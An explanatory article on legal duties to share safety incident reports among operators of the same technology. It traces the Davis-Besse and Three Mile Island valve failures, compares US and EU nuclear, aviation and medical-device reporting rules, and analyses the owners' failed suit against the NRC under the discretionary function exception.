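# Duties to share safety incident reports with other operators of the same technology

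## The 1977 valve failure that Three Mile Island's operators did not learn from

A duty to share a safety incident report is a legal obligation to tell others about a failure they might also suffer. Such duties matter most where many organisations use one design, such as airlines that fly the same model of aircraft, hospitals that use the same infusion pump, or utilities whose reactors came from the same supplier. Nuclear power, aviation and medical devices have long-standing reporting rules, and in 2025 and 2026 lawmakers extended the idea to companies that train the most capable AI models. The AI laws mostly specify who must tell the government. Any duty to tell other users is a separate matter, and most of the court decisions on it are American.

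A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The operator is whoever runs the technology, such as a power utility, an airline, a hospital, or a company that deploys an AI model. The nuclear industry also uses "operator" for the people at a reactor's controls, who are called the crew below. The manufacturer is the company that designed or supplied the technology. Onward sharing means passing a report from its first recipient to other operators of the same technology.

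In the late 1970s a failure of onward sharing in the American nuclear industry preceded the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania.

### Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant 21 miles east of Toledo, Ohio. In September 1977 it was about half a year old. The Toledo Edison Company ran it, and Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor.

In a reactor of this type, pumps drive water through the core at high pressure, which lets the water get very hot without boiling. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply, called feedwater, into steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high and should close again when it drops. If the relief valve sticks open, the crew can stop the leak by closing the block valve, a second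 valve in the same line.

Babcock & Wilcox's *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977), a letter to Toledo Edison, reconstructs the evening from computer printouts and chart recorders. At 21:34:20 a false signal of unknown origin cut the feedwater to one steam generator, and within a minute the other had lost its supply too. The reactor water heated and expanded, which raised its pressure. The relief valve received nine open and close signals in 40 seconds, then stuck open. The crew shut the reactor down by hand at 21:36:07. Water and steam kept escaping, the pressure fell, and about a minute later the high-pressure injection system's emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water.

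At 21:40:34 the crew switched those pumps off. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and their training had taught them to fear filling it completely, which the industry calls "going solid", because the tank then has no cushion of steam. The plant was losing water, but the rising level made it look as though it had too much. At about 21:42 the pressure fell low enough for water in the reactor system to start boiling, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge went off the top of its scale at 320 inches.

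The crew worked out the cause and shut the block valve at about 21:55. The leak had lasted about 20 minutes, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. It did no serious harm, largely because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and had little heat to shed.

Technicians found that a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit and that part of the valve had jammed. They made repairs, but the valve stuck again in a test on 12 October. It worked after a second repair. Toledo Edison gave its staff about eight hours of instruction and discussion after the event.

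### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Early on 28 March 1979, it was running at 97% of capacity when it lost its feedwater. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, the reactor shut down, and the valve failed to close, as Judge Troutman (1982) recounted in *General Public Utilities Corp. v. United States*, the owners' later suit against the government.

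A light on the control panel also misled this crew by indicating that the relief valve was shut. Troutman described the instrument as having failed, but the Kemeny Commission explained more exactly that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light because the valve had stuck open at the same unit about a year earlier.

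Injection started automatically, as at Davis-Besse. The crew saw the pressurizer level climbing and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted over two hours. Within an hour or two of the first shutdown, the crew also stopped the four pumps that circulate water through the core, and the core then began to come uncovered. The Commission estimated that the cladding failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the crew had not interfered with the injection.

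Two crews at two companies had made the same mistake eighteen months apart. Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 failure, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the training was at fault. He recalls that all five licensed people agreed to stop the pumps. Babcock & Wilcox taught crews never to let injection fill the pressurizer, he writes, and failed them in its certification exam if they did. The rule was right for a leak from the water-filled parts of the system but wrong for a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer, which makes the pressurizer's water level rise while the reactor system loses water.

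Derivan is defending his own decision as well as the Three Mile Island crew's, and the Commission did find that the crew acted improperly. But the Commission also described the crew as "conditioned" to hold the level steady and called some of the plant's emergency procedures inadequate. If the training was at fault, a second crew could not have found that out before the valve stuck unless someone who had studied Davis-Besse told them.

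### The eighteen months between

Several people did study Davis-Besse, at Babcock & Wilcox and at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

- 7 October 1977: Toledo Edison's licensee event report bears this date. A licensee event report is the written report that a US nuclear plant must send the NRC after certain events. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a data sheet on the case, lists three corrective actions: a watch for false signals, plans for extra alarms, and a replacement for the missing relay. All three concern equipment.
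- 1 November 1977: Kelly, of Babcock & Wilcox, wrote an internal memo pointing out that the Davis-Besse crew had stopped injection without regard to the reactor's pressure. He proposed guidelines for crews.
- 10 November 1977: His colleague Walters replied that the crew had responded as the company had trained it to. Walters assumed, and so did the training department, that in a leak the pressure and the pressurizer level would move in the same direction.
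- January 1978: An NRC official pointed out that crews were likely to make this error in an event of this kind. The NRC did not notify the utilities. In the same month the owners of Three Mile Island received a licensee event report about Davis-Besse.
- February 1978: The NRC issued the operating licence for Three Mile Island's Unit 2. At about this time, 13 months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox called for more precise instructions to crews.
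- April 1978: An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, sent Babcock & Wilcox a report asking how crews might react to a rising level and a falling pressure. His analysis also reached the NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The manufacturer took nine months to answer him.

The Kemeny Commission thought the senior engineer's warning could have prevented the accident, but it "fell between the cracks". Derivan's reading of the two November memos suggests how that can happen. Kelly, writing to people above him, asked for their "thoughts" rather than a decision, and he left out the oddest fact of the evening, that the level had risen sharply while the pressure fell. Walters, whose reply Derivan calls a sarcastic "slap down", was not an addressee of Kelly's memo. Derivan supposes that Walters's boss gave it to him with an instruction to deal with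 it.

His conclusion that nobody at the company understood this kind of leak goes too far, at least for the period after November 1977. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that if the same event had happened in a reactor at full power, an uncovered core and damaged fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". The engineer understood the danger, but the company had no effective way to get his warning to the operators of its customers' reactors.

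### The report of January 1978

When Derivan saw the television coverage of Three Mile Island, he kept wondering why its crew had not known. But Judge Weis (1984) noted in *General Public Utilities Corp. v. U.S*, the appeal in the owners' suit, that a licensee event report describing the Davis-Besse incident went to the owners, who employed the crew, and to other licensees in January 1978. The owners had not disputed this in the lower court.

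Although the report was delivered, the Kemeny Commission found that before the Three Mile Island accident no utility received information that drew attention to what a crew should do. According to Derivan, the main author of Toledo Edison's narrative had been in the control room on the night of the valve failure and had agreed with the decision to stop the pumps, so he did not describe it as an error. The NRC's regional office disliked the omission. A reader at another plant would have learned of a false signal and a faulty valve, and could reasonably have treated the report as one plant's maintenance problem.

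Even a better report might not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The technical analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and, according to the station manager, no instruction in how to screen them. Their summaries sometimes took several months to reach the right person. In the training department, that person was often too busy with other work to deal with them for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on experience at all other plants, while Davis-Besse had spent eight hours on its own event.

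### Four separate duties

A legal duty to share safety information has to specify who must disclose it and who is entitled to receive it, so a general duty on "the industry" is not enough. After Davis-Besse, there were four such pairs.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 required plant operators to notify the NRC of any defect that amounted to a substantial safety hazard, and operators also had to file licensee event reports. Toledo Edison did report, but what it reported was inadequate.

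A regulator that holds such a report may have to pass it to other operators. The same Act required the NRC to list "abnormal occurrences" for Congress every quarter and to circulate the lists widely, and the agency's own regulations required its enforcement office to notify licensees of generic problems. For urgent matters, the NRC could issue a Bulletin, which required a reply and could order specific action. A Circular was for less urgent matters and required no reply. Troutman recorded that the NRC issued neither after Davis-Besse and did not list the event for Congress. It relied on the licensee event report, the weakest of its channels. A Bulletin would at least have required somebody at Three Mile Island to reply, and so most likely to read it. The plant's owners sued the government for failing to warn them and lost.

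The manufacturer may owe its customers a warning because it sees failures across every plant it has supplied, which no single utility does. By March 1979, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The company did not tell its customers about these failures or about the Tennessee Valley engineer's concern, and it did not highlight the failures in its training courses. The owners also sued Babcock & Wilcox, and the parties settled in 1983.

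Finally, one operator may have a duty to inform another. The provisions that Troutman examined required plants to report to the NRC, and the NRC to report to Congress and the public. They did not require Toledo Edison to notify Three Mile Island's operator. The people with the most vivid knowledge of the event worked at Davis-Besse, and the training that followed was for that plant.

A strict duty on utilities to report to the regulator can discourage manufacturers from being candid with utilities. In December 1978 Lucius Cartin, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a memo that the company keep two gaps in its safety analyses, unrelated to the stuck valve, from both the NRC and Toledo Edison. *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (Ward, 1980), written while the NRC's investigation was still pending, records Cartin's explanation. He said that utilities had stricter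 reporting duties than manufacturers, so telling Toledo Edison would have been tantamount to telling the NRC. He said the NRC might then have demanded the missing work at once, and shut plants down or cut their output if it did not get it.

Cartin and his colleagues all told the investigators that they had seen no hazard in either gap. This is weak evidence that they saw none, because they said it after Three Mile Island, while their employer was under investigation. Their account of why they kept silent is more credible, because it reflected badly on the company. Toledo Edison would have had to report what it learned, so its supplier's staff had a reason not to tell it.

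## Deciding whether an event must be reported, and to whom

An operator or manufacturer that learns of a near miss must work out whether the law requires a report, how soon, and to whom. In the United States, most of these rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), where "10 CFR 50.72" means section 50.72 of title 10. The European Union has its own regulation for aviation. All three industries must report at least some near misses to a government agency, but very few rules require anyone to tell other operators.

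### The rules in force

Besides the NRC, the American agencies that receive reports are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airlines; the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents; and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
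| 10 CFR 50.72 | Nuclear plant to NRC, by telephone | Declared emergencies and listed events | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Yes, if the condition could have prevented a safety function when the plant discovered it |
| 10 CFR 50.73 | Nuclear plant to NRC, in writing | A longer list of events | 60 days from discovery | Yes, including conditions the plant has already corrected |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Nuclear manufacturers, suppliers and plants to NRC | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to inform a director or officer, then 2 days for first notice and 30 for the written one | Yes, even if nothing has happened |
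| 14 CFR 21.3 | Manufacturers of aircraft and parts to FAA | A fault that has caused, or a defect that could cause, a listed occurrence | 24 hours after the manufacturer determines this | Yes |
| 14 CFR 121.703 | Airlines to FAA | Listed faults, and any other that the airline thinks has endangered or may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours after the end of a 24-hour collection period | Yes |
| 49 CFR Part 830 | Aircraft operators to NTSB | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately; written report within 10 days of an accident | Only the listed ones |
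| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Aviation staff to employer, employer to authority | Occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours for each step | Yes |
| 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers | Device manufacturer to FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases | Yes, if they pass the recurrence test |
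| 21 CFR Part 803, hospitals | Hospital to manufacturer, and to FDA for deaths | Death or serious injury | 10 work days | No |
| 21 CFR Part 806 | Device manufacturers and importers to FDA | A correction or removal of devices to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days from starting it | Yes, once the company acts |

**Nuclear power.** The nuclear rules rely heavily on lists of physical events, which leaves a plant little room to dispute whether it must report. Under 10 CFR 50.72, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant must call the NRC within four hours if a genuine signal sends emergency cooling water into the reactor system, or if the protection system shuts down a running reactor. Both happened at Davis-Besse in 1977. The plant must also report, during the event, any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", such as a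 water level that rises while the pressure falls.

The near-miss test is more open-ended. A plant's operator must call within eight hours about any condition that "could have prevented" a system from shutting down the reactor, removing its heat, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident. Human error and bad procedures count as well as broken equipment. But the operator need not report a single component's failure under this test if a working backup in the same system could have done the same work.

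That exception keeps trivial faults out of the NRC's files. It also makes onward sharing harder, because a design fault common to many plants may first appear as one failed part with a working backup. The written report partly fills this gap. *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73, in the eCFR) requires a plant to report within 60 days if a single cause disabled two independent trains (parallel sets of equipment) of one safety system, or a train in each of several systems. But the plant must first recognise the common cause, and the rule covers only trains at that plant, so the same part failing once at each of five plants might not trigger an event report at any of them.

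The rule on what reports must contain addresses part of what went wrong after Davis-Besse. A licensee event report must now describe the event clearly enough for a reader who knows commercial reactors but not that plant. It must identify the manufacturer and model of each failed component, explain the causes and circumstances of any human error at the root of the event, and name someone who can answer questions. But the writer still has to recognise the error, which Toledo Edison's writer had not done. The report also need only mention earlier similar events "at the same plant", so a Davis-Besse report written under today's rule would not have to mention the valves that had stuck at other Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

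Part 21 covers defects in safety-related parts and services, whether or not an event has occurred. A manufacturer that finds a departure from the technical requirements of a purchase has 60 days to evaluate whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days. An operating plant that reports the defect under 50.72 or 50.73 does not have to report it again under Part 21.

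**Aviation.** American aviation law relies more on the judgment of the company making the report. A manufacturer must report a defect that "it determines" could lead to one of 13 kinds of occurrence, such as an engine failure or a fault that interferes with normal control of the aircraft. It has 24 hours to report after making that determination, but section 21.3 sets no deadline for making it. Airlines must report a list of faults, including cracks and corrosion beyond acceptable limits, and any other fault that in their opinion may endanger an aircraft. They cannot delay a report to wait for missing details.

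The NTSB's list is shorter and concerns aircraft in operation. It includes a flight control failure, a fire in flight, and the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. The aircraft's operator must notify the board immediately even if nobody was hurt, but must file a written report on an incident only if the board requests one.

The European regulation defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers someone or could do so "if not corrected or addressed". Named groups of individuals, including pilots, maintenance engineers and air traffic controllers, must report occurrences, and so must their employers. Companies must also run a voluntary reporting system for events outside the mandatory list. If a company finds a safety risk in a report, it has 30 days from the report to send the authority its preliminary analysis, and in principle three months to send the final one.

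**Medical devices.** A medical device report is a report to the FDA of a death, serious injury or malfunction linked to a device. A malfunction is any failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if the same device, or a similar one that it sells, "would be likely" to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if the malfunction happened again. The manufacturer makes this judgment itself and has an interest in concluding that harm is unlikely. The FDA's 2016 guidance limits this discretion by presuming that a malfunction that has already killed or seriously injured someone is likely to do so again. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another such case, or until the manufacturer has data showing that the chance of another is remote.

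Hospitals have no duty to report a malfunction that injured nobody, although the FDA accepts voluntary reports. The manufacturer must report only once it becomes aware of the event, so if a hospital doesn't disclose a near miss, nobody may ever have to report it. This is the largest gap in the three industries, since often only hospital staff see the event. Since 2018, the FDA has let manufacturers of many device types report eligible malfunctions in quarterly summaries, so some mandatory reports arrive later than the usual 30 days.

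Under Part 806, a manufacturer that repairs, relabels or withdraws devices to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA, unless it has already reported the action under Part 803. If it decides that no report is necessary, it must keep a record of its reasons.

### Pending changes to the nuclear rules

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under Executive Order 14300, which orders reform of the agency, but the existing reporting duties still apply to operating plants. The eCFR text of July 2026 shows no amendment to the telephone rule since March 2023, and the written-report rule was last amended in 2007. The NRC called a different measure, which lets applicants reuse government test data, "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

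The relevant proposal, from September 2026, has aims that include updating nonemergency event reporting, clarifying defect reporting and reducing routine paperwork (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. A separate proposal for microreactors also touches Part 21 (Health Physics Society, *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments*, 2026), and the Alliance expects its final version in January 2027.

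The NRC has wanted to cut the telephone calls for some time. In November 2022 its staff concluded that the agency could eliminate six of the notifications, but promised to drop the idea if the cuts would unacceptably weaken the agency's own awareness of events at plants. An earlier NRC staff draft would have removed the four-hour call for emergency cooling water entering the reactor system. The September 2026 proposal need not follow that draft, but this call matters because an event like Davis-Besse would trigger it.

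Losing a call would probably hurt other operators less than weakening the written report. According to an NRC training text, event reporting is meant to support emergency response and to feed operating experience back into plants. The calls mostly serve emergency response. Other plants learn from the analysis, which an operator can rarely supply within eight hours. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) already reduced the reporting of events "of little or no safety significance", and any further cut risks excluding an event that looks insignificant at the plant where it happened but would not at another.

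New reactors may follow different rules. Part 53, an alternative licensing framework that the NRC published in final form on 30 March 2026, has its own 60-day *Licensee event report system* and *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

### Which rules reach other operators

Whoever files a report with a regulator usually has no duty to share it with other operators. The NRC posts licensee event reports online, and the FDA runs a public database of medical device reports, so another plant or hospital can search for them. A duty to make reports available is weaker than a duty to send them, and even a report that is sent may not help. The owners of Three Mile Island received one and did not benefit from it.

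Part 21 contains the clearest American example of a duty to notify operators that applies without an agency's finding. If a supplier discovers a departure from specifications and decides that it cannot evaluate the danger, it must inform the purchasers or affected plants within five working days so that they can evaluate it. A supplier that completes the evaluation and finds a defect must tell the NRC. Its written report must describe any advice it has given or will give to purchasers, but section 21.21 does not expressly require it to give them any. Customers therefore have a stronger right to direct notice when the supplier cannot evaluate the danger than when it knows there is a defect.

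Part 806 similarly requires a device manufacturer to give the FDA copies of what it has sent to customers about a correction and a list of the customers who received the devices, but does not itself require the manufacturer to write to those customers.

Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires member governments to take "appropriate steps" to ensure that plants report significant incidents to the regulator and that important experience reaches "other operating organizations and regulatory bodies" through existing mechanisms. One of these is the international reporting system that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency. The article sets no deadline or format, and it lets each government decide which experience is important. Governments review one another's compliance at periodic meetings, but the Convention gives a utility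 no procedure for demanding another utility's report.

Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, is much more specific. It works in steps:

1. A country that first registers an aircraft of a given type tells the state of design, the country responsible for the type's design approval.
2. The country of registration makes sure that information about faults in its larger aircraft reaches the organisation responsible for the design.
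3. If the state of design finds that some generally applicable information is necessary for continued safe flight, it must send it to every country that has announced an aircraft of that type, and to any other member country that asks.
4. Each recipient must adopt the information or assess it and take appropriate action.

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the first step gives the sender a list of recipients before an incident occurs. But the exchange is between governments, and a country may notify the International Civil Aviation Organization that its own practice differs from the standard. In the European Union, national authorities must also share occurrence data through a central repository. Airlines and manufacturers must request information from it, and that information must concern their own equipment or operations.

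**Some duties depend on a finding.** Once an agency has reached a conclusion about the danger, the law obliges it to act or lets it compel others to act. Under 14 CFR Part 39, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type, when it finds that the condition exists in one product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, which other operators may be using. This is the regulators' strongest instrument because anyone who flies an aircraft without complying breaks the law.

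The NRC likewise has a duty to publicise an event as an abnormal occurrence only if the Commission "determines" that it is significant for public health or safety. That is still the test, although the list now goes to Congress annually instead of quarterly.

Section 518 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA two powers to order a company to issue warnings about a device. The FDA may, but does not have to, order a company to notify health professionals and others if it determines that a device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, that notification is necessary to remove the risk, and that no more practicable means exists. It used this power against Philips Respironics in March 2022 because it considered the company's earlier notices about a recall of breathing machines inadequate. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious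 health consequences, it must order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it.

Agencies also have the power, but no duty, to pass on a warning. The NRC can still issue bulletins, as well as information notices, which now serve roughly the same purpose as the old Circulars. The FAA publishes advisory bulletins for faults that do not justify a directive, and the FDA publishes safety communications. No general rule sets a deadline for any of these warnings.

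"May" and "must, if the agency determines" differ little in practice as long as the agency controls the determination. Operators and accident victims have gone to court over an agency's silence, with mixed results. The wording matters once the agency has made the determination, because "must" then obliges it to act.

### A harmless fault under three regimes

At 10:00 on a Monday, an electronic control unit freezes during a routine test. The freeze harms nobody, and a restart clears the fault. Dozens of other sites use the same model.

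At an American nuclear plant, the unit controls one of two emergency cooling pumps, and the second pump is available. The single-component exception applies, so the plant does not have to call the NRC under the near-miss test. It also does not have to file a written report, unless the pump had been out of service for longer than the plant's licence allowed or another reporting trigger applies.

On Wednesday at 10:00, engineers discover that the same software fault has disabled the second pump's unit. The emergency cooling function may therefore have been unavailable, so the plant must call the NRC by 18:00 that day and file the licensee event report within 60 days of the discovery.

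The manufacturer also examines the unit under Part 21. It has up to 60 days to evaluate the fault and five more working days to inform a director or officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC. If the manufacturer uses all that time, the NRC may not hear from it until about 69 days after the discovery. If the manufacturer decides on day 10 that it cannot evaluate the fault, it must tell its customers within five working days of that decision.

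**At an American airline**, the unit is part of the flight controls, and a mechanic finds the fault in the hangar. The NTSB's rule does not apply, because nobody was operating the aircraft. The airline must report to the FAA if it believes the fault may endanger a flight. The collection period ends at 09:00 on Tuesday and the report is due 96 hours later, at 09:00 on Saturday, but the weekend rule extends the deadline to Monday. The manufacturer has 24 hours to report once it determines the defect could interfere with control of the aircraft. A mechanic at a European airline would have until 10:00 on Thursday to report a fault that may represent a significant risk. If the mechanic used all that time, the airline would have until 10:00 on Sunday.

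**At an American hospital**, the unit is inside an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, and no patient is connected. The hospital does not have to tell anyone. If it does tell the manufacturer on Monday, the company must decide what would happen if the pump froze during treatment. A pump that silently stops giving a patient essential heart medication would probably meet the recurrence test, and the report would be due within 30 calendar days. If the pump sounds an alarm and a nurse can easily replace it, the company has a better argument for not reporting. The deadline drops to five work days if the company learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

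The other sites would learn of the fault in different ways, if at all. Other airlines would receive a binding directive if the FAA found that the unsafe condition was likely to exist in their aircraft. Other nuclear plants could read the licensee event report, if there was one, or wait for the NRC or the manufacturer to contact them. Other hospitals might hear nothing, because the first hospital was free to restart the pump without reporting the fault.

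## Judging whether a regulator may keep a report from other operators

An American regulator can usually withhold a near-miss report from other operators without being liable for an accident that follows. This changes if a statute, regulation or agency policy told its staff exactly what to send and they did not send it. An operator can also ask a court to order the agency to act, but the operator must already know about the problem and cannot get damages this way.

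Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave a general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of federal employees wherever a private person would be liable for the same conduct under state law. But the Act's discretionary function exception bars suits over decisions that involve policy judgment, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Another exception bars claims that arise from misrepresentation. The government relied on both when the owners of Three Mile Island sued it.

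### The owners' claim

The owners asked for more than $4 billion. They complained mainly that the NRC had known about the valve failure at Davis-Besse for eighteen months and had not properly told them what caused it or how to prevent a repeat. They also complained that the NRC had approved the design of Three Mile Island without making Babcock & Wilcox study small leaks. The company's safety analyses had generally considered openings of about five square inches, while the relief valve's opening was about one square inch.

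The NRC replied that it owed the owners nothing, because its safety rules existed only to benefit the public. Troutman, the trial judge, disagreed. The Senate report on the Energy Reorganization Act showed that Congress expected the reporting of defects to benefit electric utilities in particular, and it named valves as the components most often involved in abnormal occurrences. He concluded that the NRC had taken on some duty to monitor the industry's experience and circulate warnings, and that it owed this duty to the industry as well as the public. The owners added that utilities had not developed their own warning system because they relied on the NRC.

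Even if the NRC had a duty, the suit would fail if an exception applied. The government invoked the misrepresentation exception, arguing that keeping quiet about a hazard amounted to misrepresenting the plant as safe. Troutman accepted that description but held that the exception was mainly for commercial information, such as a federal valuation that misleads a house buyer, and did not cover safety warnings. He admitted that the earlier cases were hard to reconcile.

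Troutman's analysis of discretion followed *Griffin v. United States*, a 1974 decision that held the government liable for approving a batch of polio vaccine. The court in *Griffin* distinguished the officials' scientific judgment about test results from a policy choice. Troutman thought NRC staff had more latitude than the vaccine testers when they judged whether a fault was "generic", meaning likely to affect other plants, but not so much that a court could not examine what they did.

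In November 1982 he refused to dismiss the suit. He also sent the question straight to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, because a trial would be very expensive and the government might still be immune.

Nothing yet showed whether the NRC's scientists had decided against a warning or had simply neglected the matter. The owners therefore argued, as a fallback, that it was too early to dismiss the case on the ground that somebody had exercised discretion. Troutman did not need to decide this argument.

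### The aircraft fires that shaped the appeal

The Third Circuit delayed its decision because the U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to hear *United States v. Varig Airlines*, a case about the discretionary function exception in two aviation accidents. In July 1973, a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Varig Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The plaintiffs blamed the towel bin, which they said could not contain a fire as the regulations required. In the other accident, in 1968, a small air taxi caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas, killing all four people aboard. The trial court had found that a contractor broke safety rules when installing the fuel line to the plane's cabin heater.

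Federal officials had certified both designs, but nothing in the records indicated that an inspector had ever looked at the bin or the heater. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers for this work, while one large manufacturer estimated that it would submit about 300,000 drawings and changes for a single new wide-body aircraft. The agency therefore made manufacturers responsible for complying with the rules and spot-checked their work.

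In 1984 the Court unanimously held that the exception protected the spot-check system and the inspectors' decisions about what to check. Both involved weighing safety against limited staff and money, and Congress had not wanted courts to "second-guess" such choices in damages suits. The Court added that the FAA had a duty to promote air safety but not to insure it.

The argument that a regulator has limited resources is weaker when the complaint is that it failed to share a report. Copying a report to every airline takes far less work than examining 300,000 drawings. Most of the effort goes into working out what the report means for other operators, which nobody had done for Three Mile Island's owners.

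### Why the owners lost

In *General Public Utilities Corporation v. United States of America* (1984), the Third Circuit applied *Varig* to the NRC and held that the exception barred the owners' whole suit. The court had to assume at that stage that the NRC had been careless, but the exception applies even when an agency uses its discretion carelessly.

The court first addressed the complaint that the NRC had not investigated Davis-Besse thoroughly. Congress had told the agency to review the safety of nuclear plants but had left the method to its judgment. How deeply the NRC investigates an event depends on how many specialists and how much money it has, so the court saw no difference in principle between the NRC's investigations and the FAA's spot checks.

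The owners also complained that the NRC already had vital safety information and did not send it out, relying on the NRC's duty to publicise abnormal occurrences. But under the Act that duty covers only an event "which the Commission determines is significant", and the NRC had not determined this about Davis-Besse.

The drafting history supported this reading. The Senate's bill had left "abnormal occurrence" undefined. The committee that reconciled the Senate and House bills added the definition to make clear that the Commission would decide which events were significant enough to report.

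The owners answered that a stuck valve could have such catastrophic consequences that the NRC had no choice. The court accepted that even a layman might recognise some events as significant. But it said that others require scientific evaluation before anyone can consider their effect on public safety, and that Congress had given that whole task to the NRC. The owners' argument based on the regulation on notifying licensees of generic problems also failed, because the court considered that deciding which problems were generic involved the same balancing and belonged to the same discretionary function.

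*Griffin* did not help the plaintiffs either, because *Varig* had since protected a decision based on highly technical information. The NRC's judgment could therefore fall within the exception even though it was technical. The court also distinguished testing a vaccine against fixed specifications from evaluating an unusual event at a reactor. It quickly rejected the complaint about the plant's design because the law let the NRC decide how much information it needed from licence applicants.

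The court went further than it needed to when it said that the exception depends on the nature of the agency's function, "not whether there is an option to choose". Taken literally, this could protect an official who was required to send a warning and didn't, as long as he was acting as a regulator.

The Act also states that its definition of an abnormal occurrence does not limit a court's authority to review the Commission's determination, which might suggest that Congress wanted judges to check such decisions. The Third Circuit replied in a footnote that there is a "marked difference" between reviewing a decision directly and challenging it in a suit for damages. The legal standards would probably differ, and the threat of damages could inhibit officials in their work.

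Liability may not have this effect on safety warnings, because officials who feared a suit over silence would probably send more of them. The extra warnings could cause a different problem, since reports from other plants already took months to reach the right person at Three Mile Island. But an agency that faces no liability has less reason to send anything beyond what the law clearly requires.

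Because the discretionary function exception settled the case, the court did not decide whether the NRC had owed the owners a duty, whether it had been negligent, or whether the misrepresentation exception applied. An operator that overcomes the discretionary function exception would still have to win on these points.

### The two-part test

The lower courts had struggled with the exception for decades. Cass (1987) described the Supreme Court's earlier tests as so vague that their application remained far from certain, and thought *Varig* might clarify matters. The Court clarified the exception in *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988), reversing the Third Circuit.

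Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine in May 1979. Within a month he had caught polio from it, and the disease left him almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that federal regulators had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the test data that the law required, and had later released a batch that they knew to be below standard. The Third Circuit compared the vaccine rules with the aviation rules in *Varig* and held that the exception barred the suit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and set out two questions for such cases:

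1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy "specifically prescribes a course of action", the official must follow it, and the exception does not apply.
2. If there was a choice, did it call for a judgment of public policy? The exception protects only choices of that kind.

The Court rejected outright the government's argument that the exception covers everything an agency does as a regulator. It pointed out that Congress had protected "discretionary" functions rather than "regulatory" ones.

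Whether the agency was immune depended on what exactly the family accused it of. The claim that regulators had licensed the vaccine without the test data could proceed, because they had no discretion to do that. If they had received the data and wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standards, immunity would depend on whether applying those standards involved any policy choice, which the Court left to the trial judge. No regulation required the agency to examine every batch, but the family alleged that it had adopted its own policy of testing them all and blocking any that failed. If so, its staff had no discretion to release a failed batch. An agency can therefore lose its immunity by adopting a policy that leaves its staff no discretion.

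The U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second question much easier for the government. A shareholder in an insolvent savings and loan association, a type of bank, had sued over how federal regulators supervised it. Under *Gaubert*, if a regulation gives an official discretion, a court must presume that the official used it for the policy reasons behind the regulation. The official's actual reasons do not matter if policy considerations could have supported the decision. Day-to-day supervision can qualify as well as high-level planning.

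*Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997), a law journal article criticizing *Gaubert*, proposed protecting only decisions by officials who had authority to consider policy and "actually did" consider it. This would distinguish decisions from oversights, but courts would have to examine what officials were thinking, which would often mean questioning them under oath.

### The owners' claim under the present test

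The owners would probably still lose, but on narrower grounds than those the Third Circuit gave in 1984.

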